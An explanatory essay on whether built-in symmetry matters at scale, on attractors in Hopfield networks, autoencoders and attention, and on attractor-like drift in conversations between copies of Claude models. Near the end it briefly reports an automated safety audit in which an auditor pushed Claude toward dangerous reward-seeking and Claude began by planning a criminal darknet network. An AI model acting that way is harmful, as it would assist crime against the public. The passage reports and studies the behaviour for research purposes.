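Many people think built-in symmetry helps when data are scarce, but that a large network with enough examples will learn the symmetry anyway. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, using simulations of three to ten rigid objects that fall and collide. Given the objects at two moments, the network had to predict their positions at the next. Rotating, shifting or reflecting the whole scene, including the direction of gravity, should transform the prediction in the same way.

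They compared an ordinary transformer with one that had this equivariance built in. The input order of the objects' pieces made no difference to either network, and both moved each object as a rigid body. The training budgets ranged from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations.

With few training examples, the equivariant transformer performed far better than the ordinary one. But when the ordinary transformer was trained with augmentation, making thousands of passes over randomly transformed copies of its examples, it needed no more original examples than the equivariant one. Augmentation made no difference when each example appeared only once.

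With practically unlimited data, the equivariant transformer still had a lower loss at every budget. Brehmer and colleagues fitted these formulas for the best loss with a budget of C operations:

ordinary: L = 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant: L = 0.14 / C^0.236

By these formulas, the ordinary transformer's loss is about 2.3 times as high at the smallest budget and 1.8 times at the largest. The curves would meet near 10²⁷ operations, far outside the tested range, but the exponents are too uncertain to tell whether the gap is closing.

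According to the formula, the ordinary transformer needs about 13 times as many operations to halve its loss. However, two models with the same calculated number of operations could differ tenfold in training time, partly because the equivariant code used the hardware less efficiently. A tenfold slowdown would cancel most of the equivariant model's advantage.

*Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) therefore measured training time as well as operations. A neural force field predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one, replacing slow quantum-mechanical calculations. Rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces with it. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million examples and fitted a power law to each, in which the loss is proportional to 1/C^γ. The last column below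 is calculated from γ.

| Network | Exponent γ | Loss left after ten times more computation |
|---|---|---|
| No built-in rotation symmetry | 0.14 | 72% |
| Built in, with simple vectors | 0.17 | 67% |
| Built in, with distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.26 | 56% |
| Built in, with more detailed directional features | 0.40 | 40% |

Here the gap between the unconstrained network and the equivariant ones grew with the compute budget, and the ranking was similar when they were compared by training time. Penalizing asymmetric predictions did not help the unconstrained network catch up. With five rotated copies of each molecule, it needed six times as many operations, and its exponent stayed the same. In another test, with 100 passes over 1% of the data, augmentation prevented overfitting, but the gap to the best equivariant network kept growing.

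In Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's table, adding the simplest built-in symmetry raised the exponent only from 0.14 to 0.17. Most of the increase occurred among networks that all had the symmetry, and the exponent also rose within one equivariant design when it used more detailed directional features. How a network represents geometry may therefore matter more than whether it is exactly symmetric. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh draw a broader conclusion than these results support, that developers should not leave fundamental symmetries for the network to discover.

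### Systems without built-in rotation symmetry

The best-known counterexample is AlphaFold 3 (Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, 2024), which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins together with the molecules they bind. A protein's structure doesn't depend on which way the protein faces, so the symmetry is exact. Yet according to Brehmer and colleagues, the developers found no benefit in an equivariant architecture and used data augmentation instead. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) describes this choice as part of a recent trend in systems that generate molecular structures. AlphaFold 3 shows that excellent results don't require built-in rotation symmetry, but an equivariant system with the same data and budget might still have done better.

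Force fields provide closer comparisons. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) trained PET, a network with 730 million weights and no built-in rotation symmetry, on large collections of materials (*Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*). On a benchmark for finding stable materials, its combined accuracy score was 0.924, and the best equivariant competitor's was 0.925. On a set of molecules, a smaller version had the lowest energy errors in all seven categories and the lowest force errors in five.

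These results seem to contradict the scaling study, but the networks differed in many ways. The unconstrained network in the scaling study was basic, and the largest models had to fit on one graphics processor. PET uses a transformer to process each atom's surroundings, and it needed more passes through the data than equivariant networks. For the materials benchmark, Bigi and colleagues also averaged its predictions over many rotations. The comparison therefore shows that a good unconstrained system can match good equivariant ones, but it cannot isolate the effect of the symmetry.

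PET has other symmetries built in, and Bigi and colleagues give a simple estimate of why rotations are easier to leave out. They assume that a force field needs examples about 0.1 ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). If the farthest important neighbour is 4 ångströms from an atom, rotations move it over a sphere with an area of 4π × 4² ≈ 201 square ångströms. Dividing by 0.1² gives about 20,000 orientations, and a large data set already contains many of them. Reflection requires only one extra copy of each example. The order in which a program lists the atoms shouldn't matter either, but 30 neighbours have 30!, or about 3 × 10³², possible orders. No data set could cover these, so nearly all modern force fields build that invariance in.

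*How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) reports that transformers trained on three-dimensional shapes became more invariant to rotation as the number of augmentations increased.

### Where exactness matters

A learned symmetry usually remains approximate, even in an accurate network. Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, tested 64 trained force fields for properties that the true energy and forces must have. One test rotated a cluster of atoms and measured how far the predictions departed from exact symmetry. The score was

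S = exp(−d/0.001)

where d is the deviation. A deviation of 0.001 scores 0.37, and one of 0.01 scores only 0.00005. Most networks with built-in rotation symmetry scored above 0.98, while PET and two other families without it scored close to 0. On this strict scale, a score near 0 means that the symmetry is measurably inexact, not that the predictions are poor.

Some networks have rotations built in but not reflections, and they score much better on rotations. One of them, DPA-4-Pro, scored 0.99 for rotations and 0.04 on a test of mirror symmetry. The mirror test checked whether the network predicted a sideways stress in a crystal whose symmetry rules it out. Even a tiny stress of this kind can slowly distort the crystal in a simulation, because it pushes in the same direction at every step. Averaging the predicted stress for the crystal and its mirror image removes the error but doubles the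 computation.

Bigi and colleagues found a related problem with titanium, which has a highly symmetrical arrangement of atoms that is unstable at low temperature. In an exactly equivariant model, the forces in this arrangement are zero, so a calculation that starts there stays there. PET's small asymmetries pushed the atoms into a different arrangement. This can help in a search for a stable structure, but it is an error when studying the symmetrical one. For simulations of moving atoms, Bigi and colleagues recommend rotating the system randomly at each step so that the errors do not accumulate in one direction.

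Hänseroth and Dreßler suggest training on more rotated copies to reduce the deviation, and their test can show whether this worked. They do not regard their results as a reason to reject unconstrained networks.

### When training lacks the variation

The comparison changes when the training data show objects in only one orientation. Vadgama and colleagues trained networks to label the parts of three-dimensional objects that all faced the same way. On new objects in that orientation, a network with only shift symmetry scored 85.2 out of 100 for overlap with the correct parts, and a network with rotation symmetry scored 84.3. When the test objects were at random angles, the shift-only network scored 31.6 and the network with rotation symmetry scored 84.2. A wider version of the shift-only network took about ten times as long per pass and scored only 32.8 on the rotated objects.

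*Certified World Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in networks that predict how a system will change. Networks without built-in symmetry were trained on a limited range of angles. The largest beat a much smaller equivariant network within that range, but was at least ten times worse outside it. Its extra weights didn't make up for the angles missing from its training data, but augmenting the data with rotations over the full range closed the gap.

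### Learning how much invariance to have

Developers do not always know which symmetries a task has. A digit reader, for example, should ignore small rotations but not the half turn that makes a 6 look like a 9. In 2020 Gregory Benton and colleagues published Augerino, a method that adjusts the range of the augmentation together with the weights during training.

For rotations, the program turns each image by an angle a × u, where u is a random number between −1 and 1 and a is adjustable. Since the angle depends smoothly on a, gradient descent can change a like any weight. The training loss alone usually does little to widen the range, so the method adds a small reward for larger values of a. The range then grows until the rotations start to cause errors, which for the digits should happen well before 180 degrees. The final prediction averages the network's outputs over several random angles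 within the range. Benton and colleagues recovered the correct kinds and amounts of invariance in several tasks using only the training data, although someone still had to specify the possible transformations.

*Efficient Learning and Symmetry Discovery under Exact Invariances* (Soleymani, Tahmasebi and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for simpler learners that fit a weighted sum of fixed features. It assumes that the true symmetries form an unknown part of a known finite group. Its algorithm draws transformations at random from the group to find some that belong to the unknown part. If that part makes up a tenth of the group, about one draw in ten will belong to it.

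The algorithm doesn't have to find every symmetry, because a small set of transformations can determine the rest. A function that is invariant to one quarter turn is also invariant to two or three. Similarly, you can produce all 30! orders of 30 atoms by combining two operations, swapping the first two atoms and moving every atom one place along. Soleymani and colleagues show that their method finds the symmetry in a practical amount of time and, in theory, needs about as much data as if the symmetry had been known. They have not proved this for neural networks.

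Exact invariance can also discard useful information. For example, knowing which way an object normally faces helps to tell apart parts with similar shapes. Vadgama and colleagues gave their rotation-equivariant network the object's standard orientation as an extra input, and the overlap score on rotated objects rose from 84.2 to 85.4. The network kept its symmetry because the extra input turned with the object.

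Augmentation has benefits besides invariance, which complicates comparisons with built-in symmetry. Jonas Geiping and colleagues (2022) found that augmentation could help more than invariance alone, especially with small and medium-sized data sets. They attribute part of the benefit to the randomness it adds to training, which tends to produce weights where small changes hardly raise the loss. They also found that varied but unrealistic copies could help more than additional real examples when the test images were unlike the training data. An augmented network that performs as well as an equivariant one may therefore have learned the symmetry less well but gained from these other effects. Developers can also use augmentation in a network with built-in symmetry.

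### The "Bitter Lesson" dispute

Richard Sutton made a wider version of the argument for leaving symmetries to training in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs, which helped at first, but that general methods that could use more computation eventually overtook those programs. On this view, a specialised architecture is not worth the effort because computation keeps getting cheaper.

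AlphaFold 3 and PET fit this argument. Ordinary transformers also benefit from years of work on fast software and hardware, while equivariant networks often need operations that graphics processors handle less efficiently. But building in an exact symmetry excludes only wrong answers. The energy of an isolated molecule doesn't depend on its orientation, whereas a rule of thumb about good chess positions may be wrong. Sutton himself wrote that modern vision networks still use convolution and certain kinds of invariance, though not the older hand-designed features.

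More computation also helps little when there are few examples. Vadgama and colleagues had only 200 training samples for predicting human motion. On movements in the usual orientation, networks with built-in rotation symmetry had an error of 5.4, and those without it had an error of 5.6. On rotated movements, the errors were 5.4 and 52.7. *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)* (2026) likewise suggests that equivariance may matter most when data are scarce, but leaves open whether its results hold at larger scales.

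The evidence favours building in a symmetry when small errors would accumulate, or when the symmetry is exact and the data cannot cover it, as with reordering atoms. For rotations with plentiful data, either approach can work, and the choice depends largely on speed and how much error the user can accept.

Developers can't build in many other invariances. For example, a language model should give the same answer when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning. No known group of transformations produces all the possible rewordings, so there is no orbit over which to share weights. Developers have to teach this invariance through examples, and it may fail for wordings unlike those in training.

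## What is an attractor, and how does training create one?

A network can also map many inputs to the same result without sharing weights. If each output becomes the next input, the network may settle into the same attractor from many starting points, including some that differ in ways nobody could list.

### Fixed points, cycles and lines

Let f(x) be the state that follows state x. A fixed point is a state x for which f(x) = x, so the system stays there. For example, if f(x) = ½x + 1, then 2 is a fixed point. Starting from 6, the system moves to 4, 3, 2.5 and 2.25, halving its distance from 2 at each step. It approaches 2 from any starting number, so 2 is an attractor and its basin of attraction contains all numbers.

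The rule f(x) = 2x − 2 also has a fixed point at 2, but a system that starts at 2.1 moves to 2.2, 2.4 and 2.8. This fixed point is like a marble balanced on top of a ball, which stays there only if undisturbed. The slope of f determines whether small displacements shrink, as they do with a slope of ½, or grow, as they do with a slope of 2. When a state consists of many numbers, displacements can shrink in one direction and grow in another. The factors by which they shrink or grow are called eigenvalues, and a fixed point is an attractor if all its eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in size.

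A limit cycle is a sequence of states that repeats, and it attracts if nearby starting points end up in the same sequence. A pendulum clock, for example, returns to its usual swing after a small push. A line attractor is a continuous row of fixed points, like the bottom of a level gutter. A marble placed on the side rolls to the bottom, but it can rest anywhere along the length. The eigenvalue is therefore 1 along the line and smaller than 1 across it. Seung, in *Learning Continuous Attractors in Recurrent Networks*, warns that this is an idealisation. A real network is like a gutter that is never perfectly level, so its state drifts slowly along the line.

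All starting points in a basin lead to the same attractor, so the end result is invariant to the differences between them. If every view of a chair lies in one basin, for example, the network ends in the same state whichever view it receives. But a basin doesn't necessarily contain exactly the inputs that people would group together. It may include a stool, or leave out a chair lying on its side.

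A single attracting point also removes all information about where the system started. Seung therefore argues that a network should use a continuous attractor to represent an object with many views. When noise in the image pushes the state off the attractor, the network moves it back, while the state's position along the attractor preserves the viewpoint.

### A network of four units

*Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (John Hopfield, 1982) describes a network that stores patterns as attractors. Every unit connects to every other unit. The paper's units have the states 0 and 1, but the arithmetic is simpler with −1 and +1.

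Suppose four units have to store the pattern (+1, −1, +1, −1). Hebb's rule, which Földiák later modified with his trace, strengthens the connection between units that are active together. Here it sets the weight between two units to the product of their states, so the weight is +1 if the states match and −1 if they differ. No unit connects to itself.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
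| Unit 1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Unit 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Unit 3 | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Unit 4 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The network retrieves the pattern by updating its units one at a time in random order. Each unit multiplies the other units' states by the connecting weights, adds up the products, and sets its own state to +1 if the sum is positive or −1 if it is negative.

If the network starts from (+1, +1, +1, −1), only unit 2 is wrong. It receives (−1)(+1) + (−1)(+1) + (+1)(−1) = −3, so it flips to −1, which completes the pattern. Units 1, 3 and 4 receive +1, +1 and −1 in the starting state. These match their current values, so none of them would flip if it updated first.

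Hopfield also gave each state an energy. With these weights it is

E = −Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

where s is a unit's state and the sum includes each pair of units once. In the starting state, three of the six pairs contribute +1 to the sum and three contribute −1, so the energy is 0. In the stored pattern all six contribute +1, and the energy is −6.

When a unit flips, the energy changes by minus the change in the unit's state times its input. For unit 2, this is −(−2)(−3) = −6. A unit flips only towards the sign of its input, so the change is always negative. The network has a finite number of states and its energy falls with every flip, so the flipping must eventually stop. This argument requires symmetric weights, meaning that unit 1 affects unit 2 as strongly as unit 2 affects unit 1.

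The mirror pattern (−1, +1, −1, +1) also has an energy of −6. Reversing the sign of every state leaves the product of any two states unchanged, so a pattern and its mirror image have the same energy. The network therefore has two equally deep attractors, although it was trained on only one of them.

Of the 16 possible states, five lead to the stored pattern (the pattern itself and the four states with one error), and five lead to its mirror image. The other six can lead to either, depending on which unit updates first. For example, from (+1, +1, +1, +1), the network reaches the stored pattern if unit 2 updates first and the mirror image if unit 1 does.

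### Capacity and spurious states

Hebb's rule stores several patterns by adding together the weights for each one. The sums can create attractors that nobody stored, called spurious states. The table shows a network of eight units that stores patterns A, B and C. The units are in pairs, and both units of a pair have the same state.

| | Units 1 and 2 | Units 3 and 4 | Units 5 and 6 | Units 7 and 8 |
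|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Majority | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

The last row takes the majority state for each unit. The units receive inputs of 9, 1, 1 and −1 from left to right. Each input has the same sign as its unit's present state, so the network stays there. The energy is −12, compared with −20 for each stored pattern. The mixture is therefore a shallower attractor, but the updating rule will not move the network out once it has settled there.

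Storing more patterns also makes them interfere more with one another. Suppose 100 units store 14 random patterns and the network is in one of them. The weights from that pattern give each unit an input of 99 in the correct direction. The other 13 patterns each add a random amount, and their sum is typically about √(13 × 99) ≈ 36 in size. This sum rarely exceeds 99 in the wrong direction, but when it does, the unit flips and sends a wrong signal to all the others.

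Hopfield estimated from simulations that a network could store about 0.15 patterns per unit before errors became severe. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues, 2020) quotes the usual figure today, which is about 0.138 if small errors are acceptable, or roughly 14 patterns for 100 units. *Attractor Neural Networks* (Parisi, 1994) describes an abrupt change at this limit in very large networks. Below the limit, each stored pattern has a stable state that differs from it in at most about 1% of the units. Above it, the stable states differ from the stored patterns in 40% to 50% of the units, close to the 50% expected by chance.

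Storing too many patterns in the network makes all of them irretrievable, not just the newest ones. Hopfield found that limiting each weight to whole numbers between −3 and 3 prevents this, because new patterns then gradually replace old ones.

He also started a network of 30 units with five stored patterns from random states to see where it would end up. About 85% of trials ended in a stored pattern or its mirror image, 10% in stable states with no obvious meaning, and 5% very close to a stored pattern. Some of the ten intended attractors were up to 20 times as likely as others, so their basins must have differed greatly in size, and knowing the attractors is not enough to predict the result from a random start.

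With symmetric weights, the network always settles, even if the input resembles nothing it has stored. Parisi points out that asymmetric weights can remove spurious states, which are stable states that match no stored pattern. The network then keeps changing, apparently at random, unless it is near a stored pattern, so settling indicates that the input resembles one.

### Training a network to repair its input

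Hebb's rule stores chosen patterns in the weights without using an error signal. Gradient descent can also create attractors, but the result is harder to control. Zemel and Mozer explain in *A generative model for attractor dynamics* that each connection helps encode several attractors, so training often produces spurious attractors and badly shaped basins.

Seung compared two tasks for training a network to form attractors. The obvious one is to reproduce an image, with a penalty for any difference between the image and the output. But if the hidden layer is large enough, the network can copy its input. Every image, including random noise, is then a fixed point, and none of them attracts nearby images.

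The alternative is to damage the image and train the network to restore the original. Copying no longer works, because it would preserve the damage. Seung trained a network on small images of handwritten 2s, blanking out a random square patch that covered almost a third of each image. After training, one pass through the network partly restored a damaged 2, and another pass sharpened it. Many eigenvalues were close to 1, so the network had learned an approximately continuous attractor, along which handwritten 2s can vary.

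This method is a form of data augmentation in which the correct answer is the undamaged image. The developer chooses the kinds of damage, and training widens the basins to include images damaged in those ways.

### A running tally on a line attractor

In Seung's experiment the developer was trying to create an attractor. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, found one that nobody had asked for. They trained four types of recurrent network to judge whether a review was positive or negative. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and combines it with its activations from the previous step:

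h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t))

Here h is the list of activations and x is the word. The labels gave only the overall verdict on each review.

To find fixed points, Maheswaranathan and colleagues kept the trained weights unchanged and looked for activations that would stay the same if no word came in. They used gradient descent on

q = (1/N)‖h − F(h, 0)‖²

where N is the number of activations and the double bars measure the distance between the activations before and after one step. For the rule f(x) = ½x + 1, the same formula gives q = (½x − 1)². At x = 6 this is 4, at x = 4 it is 1, and at the fixed point x = 2 it is 0. The search can also find fixed points that repel nearby states, which simply running the network would almost never reach.

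They ran the search many times, starting from activations recorded while the network was reading, and accepted a result if q was below 10⁻⁸. In each type of network, this gave about 500 approximate fixed points, which lay close to a single curve. Positive words such as "amazing" pushed the activations towards one end, negative words such as "horrible" pushed them towards the other, and neutral words hardly moved them, so the position along the curve was a running tally of the evidence.

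The eigenvalues show how long a word's effect on the network lasts. If each new word multiplies that effect by λ, it falls to about 37% of its original size after |1/log λ| words. In a network trained on Yelp reviews, this took about 1,000 words in the most persistent direction and about 100 in the next two. The average review had about 175 words, so by the end, a word at the beginning would keep about 84% of its effect in the most persistent direction and 17% in the next two. In most other directions, the effect faded quickly.

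A tally makes the verdict nearly invariant to where in the review a word appears. This invariance usually helps, but a tally misreads phrases such as "not good", where one word changes the meaning of the next. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) examined a network trained on an artificial task in which "not" reversed the meaning of the next four words and "extremely" strengthened the next one. The network again had a line attractor, while the effects of "not" and "extremely" decayed along other directions, so it could use the order of nearby words and still add up evidence over a long text.

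According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), networks that sort texts into N categories have attractors shaped like a simplex with N − 1 dimensions, which is a line segment for two categories, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four.

### Autoencoders that store their training examples

An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input. It normally processes each input once, so it has no attractors in ordinary use, but you can repeatedly feed its output back in and see where the outputs settle. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2019) did this in *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, using networks with far more weights than they needed to fit the training data.

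A ten-layer network was trained on 500 small photographs until its error fell below 10⁻⁸. At every photograph, all the eigenvalues were smaller than 1, so each one had become an attractor. Starting from a damaged photograph and repeatedly feeding the network's output back in often recovered the original. Some badly damaged photographs led to a different training photograph with similar content.

They also started from 40,000 new photographs and 20,000 images of random noise and found no spurious attractors, so even the noise images turned into training photographs. Other networks in the study did have spurious attractors.

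The training task did not require the photographs to become attractors. Zero loss means only that each training photograph is a fixed point, and a network that copied every input would also achieve that. For a photograph to be an attractor, displacements from it must shrink in every direction, and a 64 by 64 pixel colour image has 12,288 independent directions. Yet Radhakrishnan and colleagues found attractors across several network types, optimisers and starting weights whenever the loss became low enough.

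This behaviour may not be visible in a single pass. One network, trained on 2,000 handwritten digits, seemed to copy a new digit almost perfectly the first time. But after its output was fed back in enough times, the result was one of the training digits. Someone who tested only single passes would conclude that the network had learned to copy digits in general.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also trained a network to turn each of 389 frames from the film *Steamboat Willie* into the next, and the last frame into the first. The frames became a limit cycle, so the network could start from random noise and play the whole sequence.

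Researchers had proved that autoencoders store a single training example as an attractor. *Associative Memory in Iterated Overparameterized Sigmoid Autoencoders* (Jiang and Pehlevan, 2020) extended the theory to several examples in very wide networks, using the same connection with kernel regression as Perin and Deny. The result holds only under certain conditions. For instance, the input values must be large enough.

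In *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025) suggest that attractors are so common because several ordinary parts of training tend to make a network shrink differences between inputs. Weight decay reduces the weights, the usual starting weights often already shrink differences, and noise augmentation penalizes sensitivity to small changes.

They also varied the width of the bottleneck, a narrow middle layer that all of an autoencoder's information passes through. They trained 30 autoencoders on small images, with 2 to 512 units in this layer. In the networks with 2 to 16 units, the attractors closely resembled training images, and the error on new images was high. In networks with wider bottlenecks, the attractors resembled individual training images less, and the error was lower. Too little capacity can therefore cause an autoencoder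 to store training examples, as too much can.

The attractors also changed during training. A network with a 128-unit bottleneck began with a single attractor that every input led to. Its first attractors resembled training images, but as training continued, the number of attractors grew and the error on new images fell.

### Attention as one step of a Hopfield network

Transformers pass information between words through attention heads. For each word, a head calculates a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers. It compares one word's query with every word's key and gives each word a share based on how well its key matches the query. The shares add up to 1, and the head outputs the average of the values, weighted by these shares.

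Ramsauer and colleagues showed that this calculation is almost the same as one update of a modern Hopfield network, whose states can be any numbers instead of only −1 and +1. If xᵢ are the stored patterns and ξ is the present state, the update is

ξ(new) = Σ pᵢxᵢ, where pᵢ = exp(βxᵢ·ξ) / Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ·ξ)

The dot means multiplying the numbers in the same positions of two lists and adding the products, and β controls how strongly the update favours the closest match. The stored patterns correspond to the keys, the state to the query, and the pᵢ to the shares. In a transformer, β is 1/√d, where d is how many numbers each key contains. Attention then differs only in averaging the values instead of the keys.

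Suppose the stored patterns are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the state is (0.8, 0.2). With β = 10, the shares are 0.998 and 0.002, so one update moves the state to (0.998, 0.002), which is almost the first pattern. With β = 1, the shares are 0.65 and 0.35, and further updates move the state toward (0.5, 0.5), the average of the two patterns. If several patterns are similar to one another and unlike the rest, the network can also settle near the average of that group.

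*Entropy Rectifying Guidance for Diffusion and Flow Models* (2025) explains that this update is also a step of gradient descent. The slope of the modern network's energy is ξ − Σ pᵢxᵢ, so subtracting it from ξ leaves Σ pᵢxᵢ. The step changes the activations but not the weights.

Modern Hopfield networks can store far more patterns than the original kind. For a version with states of −1 and +1, Ramsauer and colleagues quote a capacity of 2^(d/2), which is about 10¹⁵ patterns for 100 units, compared with 14 in the original. At this capacity, the basins shrink to almost nothing, so the network can't correct errors in the patterns it stores. In their own version, capacity also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and one update retrieves a pattern that is sufficiently different from the others.

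The formulas match, but the "memories" in a transformer's attention heads are the words of the current text, not training examples. A Hopfield network's weights hold its stored patterns permanently, whereas a transformer calculates new keys for each text. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) locates memories of training sequences in the layers between the attention layers. In its account, attention heads carry information about the current sequence to these layers, which use it to identify the stored sequence.

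A typical head also doesn't settle on a single word. For the heads of BERT, a language model from 2018, Ramsauer and colleagues counted how many words made up 90% of the shares. In the lower layers, many heads needed more than half the words in the text to reach 90%. In the last layers, most needed between 1/32 and 1/8 of the words, or 10 to 40 words in a text of 320. So most heads were averaging over groups of words.

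A transformer layer also takes only one step, and the next layer uses different weights to calculate new keys. Smart, Bietti and Sengupta (2025) show in *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* that stopping after one step can be better than continuing to an attractor. They gave a small transformer a set of clean examples and one noisy example from the same source, and trained it to remove the noise.

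A simple case shows why one step can be best. Suppose a signal is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and noise with a variance of 1 changes it to 0.5. The clean examples contain both values equally often, and the best β for this amount of noise is 1.

| Method | Estimate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| One attention step | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| Repeated steps until the state settles | 0 | 1.00 |
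| Retrieving the nearest stored value | 1 | 1.08 |

The signal was probably +1, but it could have been −1, and a single step accounts for both possibilities. The trained network learned the calculation that theory predicts. In one task, the best solution required two learned scaling factors whose product was 1/3, and the trained network's factors had a product of 0.327.

More recent work has kept the idea of energy but relies less on attractors. *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026) treats each part of a transformer layer as a single gradient step on an energy, without assuming that the network reaches a fixed point. *Stochastic Attention via Langevin Dynamics on the Modern Hopfield Energy* (2026) adds noise to repeated steps so the system can generate new patterns as well as retrieve stored ones. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026),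 which compares artificial networks with the brain, describes the attractor interpretation of attention as only a "functional analogy" to memory in the cortex.

A whole transformer does something closer to settling across its layers. *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval* (2026) measured how many possible answers remained active at each layer. When the prompt included worked examples, this number fell sharply in the later layers, leaving mainly the labels used in the examples. Without examples, many answers remained active. But the activations pass through each layer only once, so this narrowing does not show that nearby states would converge to the final state if the process continued.

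A transformer is in a loop when its output feeds back into its input. This happens whenever a language model adds a word to the text and then reads the extended text to choose the next word. It also happens when two models reply to each other.

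## Do conversations between language models settle into attractors?

When two copies of a language model talk to each other, the state of the system is the transcript so far, and each reply produces the next state. Unlike a recurrent network's list of activations, the transcript gets longer with every turn, so the conversation can never return to exactly the same state. We therefore have to look for any attractor in some feature of the recent replies, such as their topic or tone. Models also normally choose each word partly at random, so the same transcript can continue in different ways. An attractor here is therefore a kind of reply that conversations usually reach, rather than one fixed text.

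A theme may keep coming up in conversations between language models because of how the conversations start, rather than because it is an attractor. Researchers can test this by varying the opening message, inserting an unrelated message partway through, and letting the conversation run longer. If the models still reach the theme, return to it after the interruption, and then stay on it, that is better evidence of an attractor.

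### Paraphrases that alternate

Repeated paraphrasing is simpler than conversation because the model sees only the latest version of the text, so the exact same state can recur. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. The wording tended to alternate between two versions, even though most sentences can be reworded in many ways. For example, GPT-4o-mini's version of a sentence about the US Senate began with "In this way" in round 7, "In this manner" in round 8 and "In this way" again in round 9. Most of the other words switched back as well.

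To measure this, Wang and colleagues compared each version with the one from two rounds earlier. Their score is 1 minus the average difference, which is roughly the share of characters that would have to change to turn one version into the other. If 17 characters in 100 would have to change, the score is 0.83, and perfect alternation scores 1. For English sentences, Llama3-70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o-mini 0.83 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. A high score doesn't prove a cycle, because any two paraphrases of a sentence share some words. Better evidence is that the versions from even rounds resembled one another, as did those from odd rounds, while versions from neighbouring rounds differed more.

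The alternation makes sense because the model has to reword its input without access to the version before it. If B is the most likely rewording of A, and A is the most likely rewording of B, the text will alternate between them. Wang and colleagues therefore expected cycles in any task where the output can easily be turned back into the input. They found such cycles in four other tasks, including polishing a text and translating it back and forth.

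Choosing one of four differently worded instructions at random in each round did not stop the cycle, and neither did switching between four different models. The cycle therefore doesn't depend on the weights of one particular model. However, the program generated ten candidates in each round and kept the most probable one, which makes repetition more likely than in an ordinary conversation.

### "Spiritual bliss" in Claude Opus 4

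Unlike paraphrasing, which keeps the meaning fixed, an open conversation can move to any topic. In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card, a developer's report on its tests of a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes conversations between two copies of the model that were given only open instructions, such as "You have complete freedom".

In 90% to 100% of these conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness, self-awareness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and wrote in a spiritual or poetic style. By 30 turns, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or messages of blank space. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reported that it emerged without intentional training.

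Anthropic also counted words and emoji in 200 conversations of 30 turns. "Consciousness" appeared in every transcript, about 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in all but one. A single transcript can distort these averages. A spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per transcript, but one transcript contained 2,725 of them, about nine-tenths of the total. We also can't infer from the word counts how many conversations reached spiritual bliss, because two models can discuss consciousness at length without producing any of the later poetry.

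The open instructions were all similar, and telling a model it has complete freedom may prompt it to reflect on itself. Anthropic's automated audits are a better test of different starting points because they gave Claude a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. Claude still entered the state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions. In one audit, the auditor tried to get Claude to seek rewards in dangerous ways. Claude began by planning a criminal network on the darknet and ended with Buddhist phrases such as "The gateless gate stands open."

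So conversations that begin very differently can reach the state, but about 87% of interactions in the audits did not reach it in that time. Anthropic also reported no test of whether a conversation returns to the state after being interrupted.

When the copies could end the conversation at any time, they usually did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically had not reached the spiritual exchanges, emoji and silence. Reaching the final state therefore depended partly on the experiment's rule that the copies keep replying, even when they would otherwise have stopped.

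### Later Claude models and other developers' models

If the setup alone caused spiritual bliss, other models should reach it under the same conditions. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared several Claude models, running 200 conversations of 30 turns with each. The opening instructions were variations on "You may act freely in this open-ended context."

Both the topics and the endings varied by model. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of conversations between copies of Claude Sonnet 4, but in fewer than 5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 most often discussed the conversation itself (50%), and copies of Mythos Preview most often discussed their uncertainty about their own experience (50%).

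| Model | Ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchange of single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchange of single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish | 55% |

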